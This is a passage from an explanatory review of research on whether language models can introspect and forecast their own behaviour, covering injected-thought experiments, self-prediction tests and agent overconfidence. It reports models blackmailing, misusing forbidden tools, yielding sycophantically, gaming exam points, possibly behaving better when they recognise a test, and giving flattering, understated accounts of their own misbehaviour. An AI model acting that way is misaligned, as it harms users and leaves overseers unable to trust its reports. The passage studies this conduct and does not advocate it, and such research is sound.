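Naphade and colleagues also looked for a mechanism in Qwen3-32B, an open model. In networks of this kind, a process called attention sets how much each earlier piece of text influences the current calculation. When the researchers prompted the model to predict its later conclusion, attention at one stage of the network spread more evenly over the text. Copying this pattern into a run where they prompted it to answer immediately produced 23.9% of the difference between the two outputs. The spread of attention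 therefore helps to change the answer, but it may only mean that the network uses more of the information in the dilemma, which would improve its judgement without giving it any knowledge of itself.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a smaller model to begin its answers to 500 questions with arbitrary words, then asked it what its first or second word would be. It often gave the word it had learned. But they had restricted its replies to the 50 possible words, so a model that answered the original question would have given the right word without predicting anything. Binder and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about a property of the answer.

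### Explaining a sum and a choice

A model can add two numbers correctly and still be wrong about how it did so. Asked to explain, it may describe adding the columns and carrying the one when the network calculated the total differently. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* cites evidence that models sometimes misdescribe the mechanisms they use for calculations. The explanation probably comes from the training text, which contains many accounts of how people add and probably none of how that network does. Nisbett and Wilson thought people explained their judgments in much the same way, by drawing on common theories. A model that is wrong about its method can still correctly predict that it will answer 95.

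Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested a kind of explanation that models might be better at giving. One of the researchers, Adam Morris, had led the study of how accurately people report the weights behind their choices of homes and films. The team invented 100 characters and gave each a type of decision and random weights for five relevant attributes. "Macbeth", for instance, chose between flats based on attributes such as size and ceiling height. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without stating the weights.

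The researchers then had the models make new choices as each character and estimated the models' weights from those choices. The estimates correlated 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended weights, so the training had largely worked. In fresh conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making the choice and report only the weights.

| Correlation with the weights the trained model used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
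|---|---|---|
| Guesses by the model before any training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on reporting weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The weights were random and the untrained models could hardly guess them, so general knowledge about what people want in a flat can't explain these reports. The models also couldn't have inferred the weights from their earlier choices, because those were in other conversations. The further training on correct reports for half the characters improved reports about the other half. According to Plunkett and colleagues, it also improved reports about preferences the models already had.

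But an untrained model isn't an equally informed outsider, because it wasn't trained on Macbeth's choices. In the human study, observers saw every choice the person had made. An equivalent test would train an unrelated model on the same 5,000 choices, presented as a record of what the characters did, and then ask it for the characters' weights. Without this comparison, we can't rule out that GPT-4o learned from the examples that Macbeth likes high ceilings, as any reader might, and stored this as a fact about Macbeth. Plunkett and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether the models introspected.

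The weights themselves may offer a way to tell, because the models didn't learn them perfectly. Suppose the examples imply a weight of 80 for ceiling height, but the model's choices show that it uses 50. If the model reports a weight close to 50, that would suggest it has access to its own decision process, while a report close to 80 would suggest it has remembered what the examples showed. This test would take many cases, because the intended weights are usually close to the ones the model actually uses.

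### Detecting an injected thought

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, changed a model's inner state directly and asked whether the model noticed. A network calculates in a series of stages, called layers, each of which produces activations that feed into the next. To find a pattern of activations that stands for a word such as "dust", he recorded the activations when the prompt asked about dust and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the result to the activations at one layer:

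new activations = old activations + strength × pattern for "dust"

Researchers told the model that they could inject thoughts into its network, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what the thought was about. The prompt was identical on injection and control trials, so nobody who saw only the prompt could have told the trials apart.

A trial counted as a success only if the model first said that it detected something and only then named the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, which Lindsey found by trying many of each. The ordinary versions of Claude never reported a thought in 100 control trials, so their true false-alarm rate is probably below about 3%, which is too low for guessing to explain the successes.

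Lindsey tested whether injection simply made the model more likely to say yes. He injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the normal answer is no, and the model did not say yes more often. He also tested whether the model claimed to detect a thought because doing so let it talk about dust. When he told it to name a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, the success rate was still 18%.

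The model failed in the other 80% or so of trials. Sometimes it reported no injected thought but was obviously influenced by one, as when it added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". Stronger injections made it talk about the concept without recognising anything unusual, or produce garbled text. The prompt's explanation also seems to matter. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

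Another of his experiments resembles the choice-blindness studies, in which people defended a choice they hadn't made. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into its activations from before the answer, the model tended to accept the word as its own and give a reason for it. So its judgment seems to have depended on those earlier activations, and not just on whether the word suited the conversation. This also made the model easy to fool, since the researcher could plant evidence of an intention it hadn't had.

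### What does the model detect?

Other researchers have reproduced the detection result in open models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs of detection in a model with 32 billion weights, even though the researchers injected the concept only while the model read the first part of the conversation. The signal appeared in the probabilities of the possible replies, which can reveal a tendency to say yes that isn't visible in the printed reply.

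In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 injected concepts. At the best layers, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent replies and Llama in 31.7%, but they named the right concept in at most 13.9% and 12.9%, respectively. Neither model gave a false alarm in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

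When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete words. If the models could partly identify the injected concept, their wrong guesses would probably be related to it, such as "lake" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened but not what it is. The injection may produce a correct name by making the model more likely to say the word, without the model recognising the concept.

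In a further experiment, the researchers put the injected word into the conversation in advance by changing the model's first reply from "Ok" to "Bread". This raised Qwen's rate of naming the concept by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. The larger effect on naming suggests that the two abilities depend on partly separate mechanisms.

Their other controls weaken the evidence somewhat. At many layers, the models were as likely to report that another model had received an injection as that they had. Even at a layer where this didn't happen, an injected Qwen answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than either, so some effect remains, but the raw detection rates clearly include some tendency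 to answer yes to strange questions.

Singh and colleagues tested whether models can detect that the disturbance is internal. In Lindsey's experiment, every trial with an injection was unusual and every trial without one was normal, so a model that detected only that something was odd could have done just as well. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported this as an injected thought. Even when the researchers added a third option for reporting that the prompt had been manipulated, the models couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart.

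Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, which might do better. They don't dispute that detecting an injection requires privileged access in their sense, since the text alone doesn't reveal it. But they object that a simple alarm could produce the same reports, such as a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. This rule would depend on the model's inner state and could be very accurate, but few people would say that it reflects on its own thoughts. To establish introspection in their strong sense, researchers would have to show that the model represents its own states as states.

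### Reports that an outsider can match

Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan proposed a less demanding, "lightweight" definition of introspection in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025). It requires only that a self-report be accurate and that the state it describes help cause the report. Their example was the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. They asked Google's Gemini to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. Gemini answered correctly, apparently by considering how creative the sentence was.

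Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition is too easy to satisfy. If someone takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes, he can correctly report a fever, but he hasn't learned of it by introspection. They propose defining introspection as a process that gives an AI system information about its internal states more reliably than a third party with no special knowledge of the situation could get it using the same amount of computation or less.

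They repeated the temperature test with two GPT and two Gemini models, at temperatures from 0 to 2, and varied the kind of sentence they asked for. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second test, a model judging its own temperature was no more accurate than a different model that saw the same request and sentence, and neither did better than chance.

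This settles the matter for these models, but it is odd to expect a model to know its temperature. The program that draws the words applies the setting after the network has finished its calculation, so no activation represents the temperature when the model starts writing. The only trace is in the words the program draws. In principle, a model could notice that it keeps writing words it had given a low probability, and another model couldn't know those probabilities as precisely. The results give no sign that these models do this.

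Singh and colleagues found a similar problem with a test that does concern activations. Li Ji-An and colleagues had sorted sentences about everyday conduct into two groups according to the activations each one produced in a model. After seeing some sentences labeled by group, the model predicted the labels of new ones well above chance. This may not show that the model knows its own activations, because a reader might be able to sort the sentences by meaning, without looking inside the network. For example, a sentence about being kind to a baby and one about being cruel to it produce different activations because they mean different things.

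To check, Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the numbers that stand for the words before the network has processed them. It predicted the labels that were based on the main patterns in the activations at least as well as the model did. For labels that depended on the moral content of the sentences, they instead shuffled the moral labels before using them to define the pattern to look for, so that the groups still reflected real activations but no longer had an obvious meaning. A model that could read its activations should still have been able to learn these groups from examples, but its accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the larger group.

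Ji-An's group also claimed that models can control their activations. *In-Context Neurofeedback* tested this by having models try to raise a score that depended on their activations. The models had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns, so they couldn't raise the score by writing something more cheerful. In a typical comparison, the measured activations drifted upwards whether the researchers rewarded an increase, rewarded a decrease or gave random scores. Some differences between these conditions were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent across four models and three sets of sentences.

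### Which results survive the controls?

The table lists the main results and the outsider or control, if any, that each was tested against. A result that hasn't been tested against a control may still hold when it is.

| Result | What it survived | What it failed or hasn't faced |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a property of one's own answer (Binder) | An outsider trained on the same examples, and a change in behaviour | Hasn't faced a separately trained near twin |
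| Predicting oneself without training (Naphade) | Other models given the same task | Hasn't faced a near twin or a flat 50% forecast |
| Reporting decision weights (Plunkett) | Guesses by an untrained model | Hasn't faced an outsider trained on the same choices |
| Detecting an injected concept (Lindsey) | Identical prompts without an injection, and unrelated questions | Open models failed to distinguish an injection from a strange prompt |
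| Predicting labels based on activations (Ji-An) | Ordinary guessing | Failed against a classifier that saw only the input, and with shuffled labels |
| Reporting temperature (Comşa and Shanahan) | Nothing in the later tests | Failed against another model that read the same sentence |

Two results therefore support privileged access fairly well. Some models can learn to predict features of their short answers better than an outsider with the same record of their behaviour, and some can notice an injected disturbance that doesn't appear in the text. Neither result shows that a model can observe how it reaches a decision. A model that simulates itself gets the result of a calculation without the steps, and a model that detects an injected disturbance seems to learn little more than that something is unusual.

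Whether an outsider can match even these abilities depends on what the outsider is allowed to use. Someone who can give the model the original prompt can read the second letter of its answer, which takes about as much computation as asking for a prediction. Self-simulation might then not count as introspection under the strict definition in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. Song and colleagues nevertheless cite Binder's result as evidence of privileged self-access, so they presumably have in mind an outsider who must predict the answer without running the model.

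An outsider who can read the activations is in an even stronger position. She could compare them with those from a normal run and find an injected concept far more reliably than Claude, which succeeds 20% of the time. Nobody, including the student's roommate, can run a copy of the student or read her brain in that much detail. A model therefore has an advantage over an outsider only when the outsider has to rely on records of what the model has written.

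## Can a language model say how it will behave across situations and long tasks?

A model that can predict the second letter of its next answer may still be unable to predict how often it backs down when a user insists it is wrong. Developers usually care more about habits like this, which show up only over many conversations, than about details that depend on a single prompt. They can test a model in only a small fraction of the situations it will meet, and tests of long tasks are expensive, so it would save them a lot of work if they could ask the model what it would do.

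Blandfort and Pawar tested how well the answers predict behaviour. They measured nine kinds of behaviour in nine models from six companies. Three of these, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were frontier models, meaning they were among the most capable AI models. They ran each of these three with and without written reasoning and counted the two versions separately, which made twelve entries in all.

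The behaviours ranged from blackmail to treating applicants differently because of their age or race. In one test, the model worked for an airline and had to follow its rules, while a simulated customer kept demanding something the rules forbade. For comparison, another test measured accuracy on exam questions.

### How the test works

One of the nine tests measures sycophancy, which here means giving up a correct answer because the user disagrees.

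1. The model answers 20 multiple-choice questions in a subject, such as law.
2. Whenever it is right, the user claims that a different option is correct and asks it to reconsider.
3. The share of correct answers that it then abandons is its measured rate for that subject.
4. Separately, the researchers describe the situation and ask the model how often, out of 100 such cases, it would change its answer.
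5. They do the same for other subjects and correlate the predicted rates with the measured ones.

Suppose a model gives in on 10% of geography questions and 60% of ethics questions. A good predictor should estimate a higher rate for ethics, even if both estimates are somewhat off.

When the researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how often it would give in to a user's objections, it predicted 0% for every subject. A correlation isn't defined when all the predictions are the same, so they counted it as zero. When they showed the model the exact questions and objections, its predictions correlated 0.20 with its behaviour. The average rate at which other models gave in, which doesn't rely on Llama's predictions, correlated 0.37 with Llama's behaviour.

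A model that correctly gave its overall average for every subject would also score zero, because correlations measure only discrimination.

### Answers about AI in general

The table gives the average correlations across all the behaviours and models.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same question about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 |
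| The model, shown its own measured rates in other situations | 0.19 |
| A different model, shown the same rates | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The same question about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, shown the exact items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Giving the model more information helped, but asking it about itself rather than about AI agents in general did not. When the model was shown the exact items, the two questions worked about equally well. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.10 in favour of the general question to 0.03 in favour of the question about the model itself.

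The last two rows put a single model's answers at a disadvantage, because the 0.35 row uses an average of other models' answers, and averaging several forecasts usually cancels some of their errors. Blandfort and Pawar also made a fairer comparison, checking each model's answers against its own behaviour and against every other model's behaviour. The average correlations were 0.27 and 0.25, respectively. If the answers had been specific to the model giving them, the first correlation should have been clearly higher.

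The 0.53 comes from measuring other models in the same situations, which provides far more information than a model has when someone asks it what it would do. The researchers use this figure to separate what models share from what is specific to each, not as a standard that self-prediction has to beat.

In the rows on measured rates, Claude Sonnet 4 did better than the model whose record it read. In the similar experiment on choices between homes, observers who saw all of another person's choices did worse than that person. Claude Sonnet 4 might just have been better at reading records, so the researchers also had six smaller models read their own records and one another's. From these records, the models predicted their own behaviour (0.24) no better than they predicted one another's (0.25).

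### Was there anything to know?

A model can't show self-knowledge on a test where all models behave alike. To estimate how much of each behaviour was peculiar to a model, the researchers used

model-specific share = 1 − (r/c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average rates, and c is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach given measurement noise. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 56%.

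The share was only about 4% for accuracy on exam questions, because models do poorly on the same subjects, and about 97% for breaking the airline's rules. So almost nothing about a model's exam accuracy was peculiar to it, and its failure to predict its rule-breaking tells us more about its self-knowledge. But the share is only an upper limit on self-knowledge, since a model may be unable to report some of what is peculiar to it.

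The models did seem able to predict a little of their own behaviour. After allowing for other models' behaviour, answers based on the exact items still had a correlation of 0.12 with what the model did (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20). Most of this correlation came from demographic bias and sycophancy. It might reflect self-knowledge, or the model may have used cues in the questions that would help anyone predict how an AI system would react to them.

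### The flattering shift

Naming the model in the question changed its answers. On the six tests where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general (95% interval 11 to 19 points). When the models could see the exact test items, the difference was 9 points. On exam questions, where a high rate is good, they predicted slightly higher rates for themselves than for AI agents in general. This pattern resembles that of the students who overpredicted their own good behaviour more than their peers'.

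A model's flattering answer about itself is sometimes more accurate than its answer about AI agents in general. In one test, an exam offered more points for an option that the model believed was wrong. Models underestimated how often they would choose that option by 2 percentage points on average, while their estimates for AI agents in general were 31 points too high. Across all the tests, asking about AI agents in general removed most of the average bias, but the typical answer missed by 27 points, compared with 25 when models were asked about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added their analysis of the shift between the two kinds of answers after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they had planned.

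The shift may arise because the two questions prompt different kinds of answer. When the researchers changed only the subject of the question, the share of answers of exactly zero fell from 72% for "you" to 49% for AI assistants in general. They suggest that "would you?" prompts a statement of policy, such as "I would not", while the general question prompts an estimate of frequency. This fits Anscombe's distinction between intentions and estimates well, although a model's "I would not" need not express anything like a person's intention. A developer who treats this statement of policy as a forecast will be too optimistic.

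More explicit questions made some answers less realistic. With only a vague description, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted on average that it would take the extra points 75% of the time. After the researchers explained that this meant choosing a wrong answer for points, it predicted 0%.

To test whether the models had self-knowledge that they weren't reporting, the researchers borrowed a technique from surveys on embarrassing subjects. They gave a model a list of behaviours and asked only how many it would engage in, so it never had to admit to a particular one. They then compared the counts for lists with and without the behaviour they were studying. In the smaller models, the resulting predictions had an average correlation of 0.00 with actual behaviour, so the technique revealed no hidden self-knowledge in them.

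### More capable models

More capable models were not detectably better at predicting themselves. On the four tests that allowed a fair comparison, the frontier models' correlations were 0.02 higher than the smaller models', with a 95% interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so a real improvement is still possible. Across all twelve entries, those that scored higher on exam questions also tended to describe themselves more accurately (correlation 0.48), but with so few entries this could be chance (p ≈ 0.12).

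Written reasoning helped two of the three frontier models when they could see the exact items. It also improved their answers about AI agents in general, which suggests that it made them better at working out what an AI system would do with the items.

The scoring also leaves out some correct predictions. On the test of misuse under pressure, every model denied that it would use a forbidden tool. For GPT-5.5, and for Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning, the denial was true in all ten test situations. The researchers excluded these cases because a rate that is always zero can't correlate with anything. A developer couldn't have learned much from the denials, since the models that did misuse the tool gave the same answer. But the average understatement of harmful behaviour would be smaller if it included the models whose denials were true.

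### Training a model on its own record

If models lack a record of their own behaviour, training could supply one. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often four models answered yes to a large set of yes-or-no questions, then fine-tuned each model to predict its own rates. Each training example gave the model several questions of one kind, and the model had to predict how many times out of 100 it would answer yes. The correct answer was its measured rate.

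The researchers scored the models using each one's tendency to say "yes" regardless of what "yes" means. They measured this tendency as the difference between how often a model endorsed a behaviour when endorsing it required "yes" and how often it did so when endorsing it required "no". This difference varies a lot between models, so general knowledge about AI is little help in predicting it. The table gives the results on kinds of question not included in the training.

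| Model | Before training: correlation with its own behaviour | After training: correlation with its new behaviour | After training: correlation with its old behaviour | Average change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 27 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 5 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 12 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 4 points |

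All four models became better at predicting themselves, but the training also changed their behaviour, so the record they were trained on described their behaviour before training. The researchers could measure the new behaviour and train on that, but this might change the behaviour again. The process would end only at a fixed point, where training on a record of the model's behaviour doesn't change that behaviour. The researchers ran one round, and Gemma came close to a fixed point.

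They conclude that a retrained model's predictions about itself partly describe its old behaviour, especially if its behaviour has changed a lot. Qwen fits this, since its predictions matched its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. But Llama changed the most, and in the same table its predictions matched its new behaviour better. So the problem is real, but the results from four models don't show that it grows with the size of the change.

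The gains were also narrow. After training, Llama's descriptions of its own demographic bias improved by 0.22. But the average of other models' behaviour also predicted Llama's behaviour better, by 0.13, because the training had made Llama more like them. So only about 0.09 of the improvement was specific to Llama. No model improved consistently across the other tests.

The researchers also repeated the type of training that teaches a model to predict a property of its answer to a single prompt. This raised Llama's accuracy at that task from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its descriptions of its behaviour across situations were barely more accurate, with the average correlation rising from 0.18 to 0.19. Results were similar for three other models.

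They offer a possible explanation. A model forms its answer to a single prompt within one forward pass, so training only has to connect the self-prediction to something already there. How often the model gives in to users is a pattern across thousands of forward passes, and no single pass contains it. The model can then only learn the rate as a fact, as it might learn the population of a town. They didn't look inside the networks, so this is still a hypothesis.

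### How much the result can bear

The averages are more reliable than the results for any one model on any one test. Each correlation for the airline's rules is based on only seven situations, too few for a precise figure. Blandfort and Pawar wrote down thirteen predictions before looking at the final test results. Nine held, one partly held and three failed, including the prediction that self-knowledge would be concentrated in tool misuse and exam accuracy.

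Long tasks are a harder case than the table suggests. In most of the tests with tools, the "exact item" shown to the model was only the opening of the task. The model had to predict its eighth reply to the customer without knowing what the customer would have said by then, so a poor forecast might reflect missing information more than a lack of self-knowledge. In the blackmail scenarios, by contrast, the models saw all the emails, but they still predicted rates of misbehavior close to zero. Among the models that sometimes did misbehave, the predictions were 33 points too low on average.

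Those scenarios were also the only case where rehearsal worked well. The researchers had another model invent similar situations from a short description, then watched how the tested model behaved in them. Its behaviour in the invented situations correlated 0.56 with its behaviour in the real test. Across all nine tests, the correlation averaged only 0.14, so this method did worse than asking about AI in general and was far more expensive.

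All nine tests are public, so models may have read about them during training, which should have made the questions easier. A model might also recognise a test and behave better than usual, in which case an accurate description of its usual behaviour would count as an error.

### Models that describe what they learned

Betley and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Tell me about yourself*, subtitled "LLMs are aware of their learned behaviors". They trained models to have specific behavioural traits and tested whether the models could describe them, according to *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025).

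This is compatible with the poor results on sycophancy, because the two experiments test different knowledge. If a model trained on examples in which it always takes the riskier of two bets describes itself as a risk-taker, the description will be right in almost every situation and will set it apart from other models. The sycophancy experiment tests whether a model can identify the subjects on which it gives in more often, and it could fail at this even if it correctly described itself as giving in easily. Researchers also instil the risk-taking with a consistent set of examples, whereas most of a model's habits are side effects of training on everything else.

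An accurate description of a trained trait would not by itself show that the model has privileged access to it. Showing that would require a comparison with an outsider trained on the same examples, as it would for the reports about Macbeth's taste in flats.

### When stated preferences predict behaviour

A model's preferences might also help predict what it will do. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* They asked five frontier models to choose between pairs of possible donation recipients, from a list of 72, and used the choices to work out a ranking for each model. When the models ranked 36 of the recipients directly, they gave almost the same order as in their paired choices, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

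The researchers then gave the same models other requests in separate conversations, without mentioning preferences.

| Behaviour | Relation to the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to donate to | Correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
| Dividing $100,000 among recipients | Correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 in all five |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less-preferred recipients in all five (0.57 to 0.83) |
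| Answering reading questions to win money for a recipient | Slightly more accurate for preferred recipients in two models, the opposite in one, no clear relation in two |
| Longer tasks with tools, to benefit a recipient | No effect found |

Models' stated preferences predicted their advice extremely well, but hardly predicted how well they performed tasks. Even in the model with the clearest effect on reading questions, accuracy ranged only from 88.9% to 89.5%, a difference of about 64 correct answers out of 9,427. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may outweigh their preferences when they have a task to do. They tested the longer tasks with only ten recipients and warn that they could have missed a small effect.

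The advice result is less surprising than a correlation of 0.98 suggests, because "Which of these do you prefer?" and "Which of these should I donate to?" are nearly the same question, and the same associations could produce both answers. The models also only stated preferences, which the researchers then used to make the predictions. Like the students who rated their relationships, a model could give useful evidence about its behaviour and still predict that behaviour badly.

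The study also did not compare models with outsiders. If most models prefer the same recipients, one model's ranking would predict other models' advice almost as well as its own. Blandfort and Pawar make this criticism of earlier work in general, and their own results show why it matters.

The models' stated reasons for refusing resemble the explanations Nisbett and Wilson studied in people. On the reading questions, one model refused more often when the money would go to a recipient it ranked low. In those cases it was also more likely to say that helping would be cheating, though the request was the same for every recipient. Someone who relied on that stated reason would expect the model to refuse equally often whoever received the money.

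Other researchers have found larger gaps between what models say and what they do. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites Gu and colleagues, who found substantial differences between models' stated preferences and their choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their answers to questions, then used those estimates to predict their choices in the last round of several games, when they had no later rounds to plan for. The most consistent mismatch concerned how much money the model itself would end up with.

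A model can choose consistently between outcomes and still show such a gap between its preferences and its behavior. For *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), researchers used some of a model's choices between pairs of outcomes to rank the outcomes, then used the ranking to predict its other choices. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average across seven models and four subjects, but the paper's subtitle reports "a utility-behavior gap". The size of a gap may also depend on how researchers ask about preferences. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) argues that many studies force models to pick one of two options, which mixes their real preferences with other influences on the answer.

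### Predicting success at a task

Someone giving a task to an AI agent may care more about whether the agent will succeed than about its habits. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their chances of success before, during and after a task, and found them overconfident at every stage. Some agents predicted success 77% of the time but succeeded 22% of the time.

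Barkan and colleagues asked models for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks, then had them try. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at giving higher forecasts to tasks they solved than to tasks they failed. Claude models improved on both measures with each more capable version, while GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which their makers have since replaced.

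In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline nine programming jobs in a row. Success paid $1 and failure cost $1. If p is the chance of success, the average profit on a job is

p × $1 − (1 − p) × $1 = $(2p − 1)

The researchers chose the jobs so that each model could do half of them. A model that forecasts an 80% chance of success on each job accepts them all, because that forecast implies average earnings of 60 cents a job, but on average it earns nothing. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their forecasts, so their losses came mostly from errors in the forecasts.

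The models received the result of each job they took, and some learned from it. By the fifth job, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of the jobs offered, and its profits rose. Its forecasts of success fell much less than its acceptance rate, and it became no better at telling which jobs it could do. It could already do this to some extent at the start, and after a few failures it turned down the jobs that looked worst. GPT-4.1 received similar feedback but kept accepting nearly as many jobs as before. No model lost its overconfidence completely.

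### Does an agent learn as it goes?

Barkan and colleagues reasonably expected an agent to forecast better as it got further into a task. They gave ten models 499 real software problems, allowed up to 70 tool calls on each, and asked for a new forecast after every call.

The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on the problems they would solve, which at first made their forecasts more informative. But it also rose slowly on the problems they would fail, and by the later steps they could distinguish the two less well than at the start. Most OpenAI models got somewhat better at distinguishing them, but only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Only four of the ten models distinguished them significantly better after submitting their solution than after the first step. Models trained to reason in writing did no better than the others.

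Kaddour and colleagues similarly found that agents' forecasts before starting a task tended to distinguish success from failure better than their reviews of the finished work, even though the agents had less information when they made the forecasts. The difference was not always significant. It may arise because an agent halfway through a task has mostly its own work to judge from, and that work will look sound if the agent has missed the mistake. Calibration was best when the researchers told the agent to look for bugs.

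These figures combine two kinds of error, because an agent predicting its own success has to know both what it will do and whether that will be right. It could predict every line of its program and still not realise that the program is wrong. It will also look overconfident if the tests reject some of its correct solutions.

Good forecasts of success don't require much self-knowledge. In Blandfort and Pawar's comparison, a model's accuracy on each exam subject correlated 0.83 with other models' accuracy. An agent that knew which tasks are hard for AI systems could therefore do well at telling the tasks it would complete from those it would fail, without knowing anything particular about itself.

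*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) separated these abilities. At each step, an agent in a simulated household stated how confident it was of eventually completing its task, and training rewarded it for confidence that matched the outcome. To measure calibration, the study grouped forecasts by stated confidence, compared each group's confidence with its success rate, and averaged the differences. For the ten students in the invented voting example, the average difference would be 0.25, since half were off by 10 points and half by 40. Training reduced the agent's average from 0.42 to below 0.12 without making it less successful.

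After training, the agent could predict from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail. It was much worse at predicting which attempts at the same task would fail, though it showed some early sign of this ability on a second set of text-based tasks. Two attempts at one task begin with the same weights and instructions. They diverge because of the random sampling of each word and what the agent then encounters, and most of that has not happened yet at the first step.

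## How large is the uncertainty of a self-prediction, and what reduces it?

A self-prediction can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with self-knowledge. Suppose the student gives herself a 90% chance of voting and then stays at home. She may overrate her chances at every election (bias), or she may be poor at distinguishing the elections she will vote in from those she will skip (poor discrimination). Her vote may really have been a matter of chance, and this was the one time in ten that she stays at home. A burst pipe may have kept her in, or she may have changed her mind between Thursday and Tuesday after reading something that put her off both candidates. These errors need different remedies, and a single missed vote isn't enough to tell which one occurred.

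### Dividing up the error

With many predictions, it is possible to say more. A common measure is the mean squared error: take the difference between each prediction and the outcome, square it, and average the results. It splits exactly into three parts:

mean squared error = bias² + (s_p − s_a)² + 2·s_p·s_a·(1 − r)

Here s_p and s_a are the standard deviations of the predictions and the actual outcomes, and r is the correlation between them. The first part is the error from predicting too high or too low on average. The second comes from predictions that vary too much or too little compared with the outcomes, and the third comes from imperfect discrimination.

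In the invented voting example, ten students had a bias of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.6. Half of them said 0.9 and half said 0.6, so the spread of their predictions was 0.15. Half voted, so the spread of the outcomes was 0.5. Their mean squared error was

0.25² + (0.15 − 0.5)² + 2 × 0.15 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.0625 + 0.1225 + 0.06 = 0.245

If all ten had said 50%, the error would have been 0.25, so by this measure their self-knowledge barely helped, even though the correlation was respectable. Subtracting 0.25 from every forecast would reduce the error to 0.1825. Replacing 0.9 and 0.6 with 0.8 and 0.2, the rates at which the two groups actually voted, would reduce it to 0.16. To reduce it further, the students would need new information, such as what distinguished the one confident student who stayed at home from the four who voted.

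The formula separates errors by their form, not their cause. A flu outbreak on election day would show up mainly as bias, because it would keep many students home at once. Unrelated mishaps that affect a few students at each election would mainly lower the correlation.

### Chance in the behaviour itself

Suppose that a language model, given exactly the same request each time, deletes an old file in 30% of runs. A forecaster who knows everything about the model will give a 30% chance of deletion every time. She will be off by 0.7 when it deletes the file and by 0.3 when it doesn't, so her expected squared error per run is

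0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.147 + 0.063 = 0.21

If a behaviour has probability p, a forecaster who doesn't know how the random draws will come out has an expected squared error of at least p(1 − p). This minimum is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.05 when p is 5%. An error of 0.21 is therefore the best possible score when p is 30%, but a bad one when p is 5%.

This limit applies to single runs. Over 100 runs, the share in which the model deletes the file will fall within 9 percentage points of 30% about 95% of the time. A developer can therefore get a much more accurate answer by asking how often the model will do something than by asking whether it will do it next time. Researchers can't repeat the student's Tuesday a hundred times under identical conditions, so they don't know how much of her unpredictability is chance.

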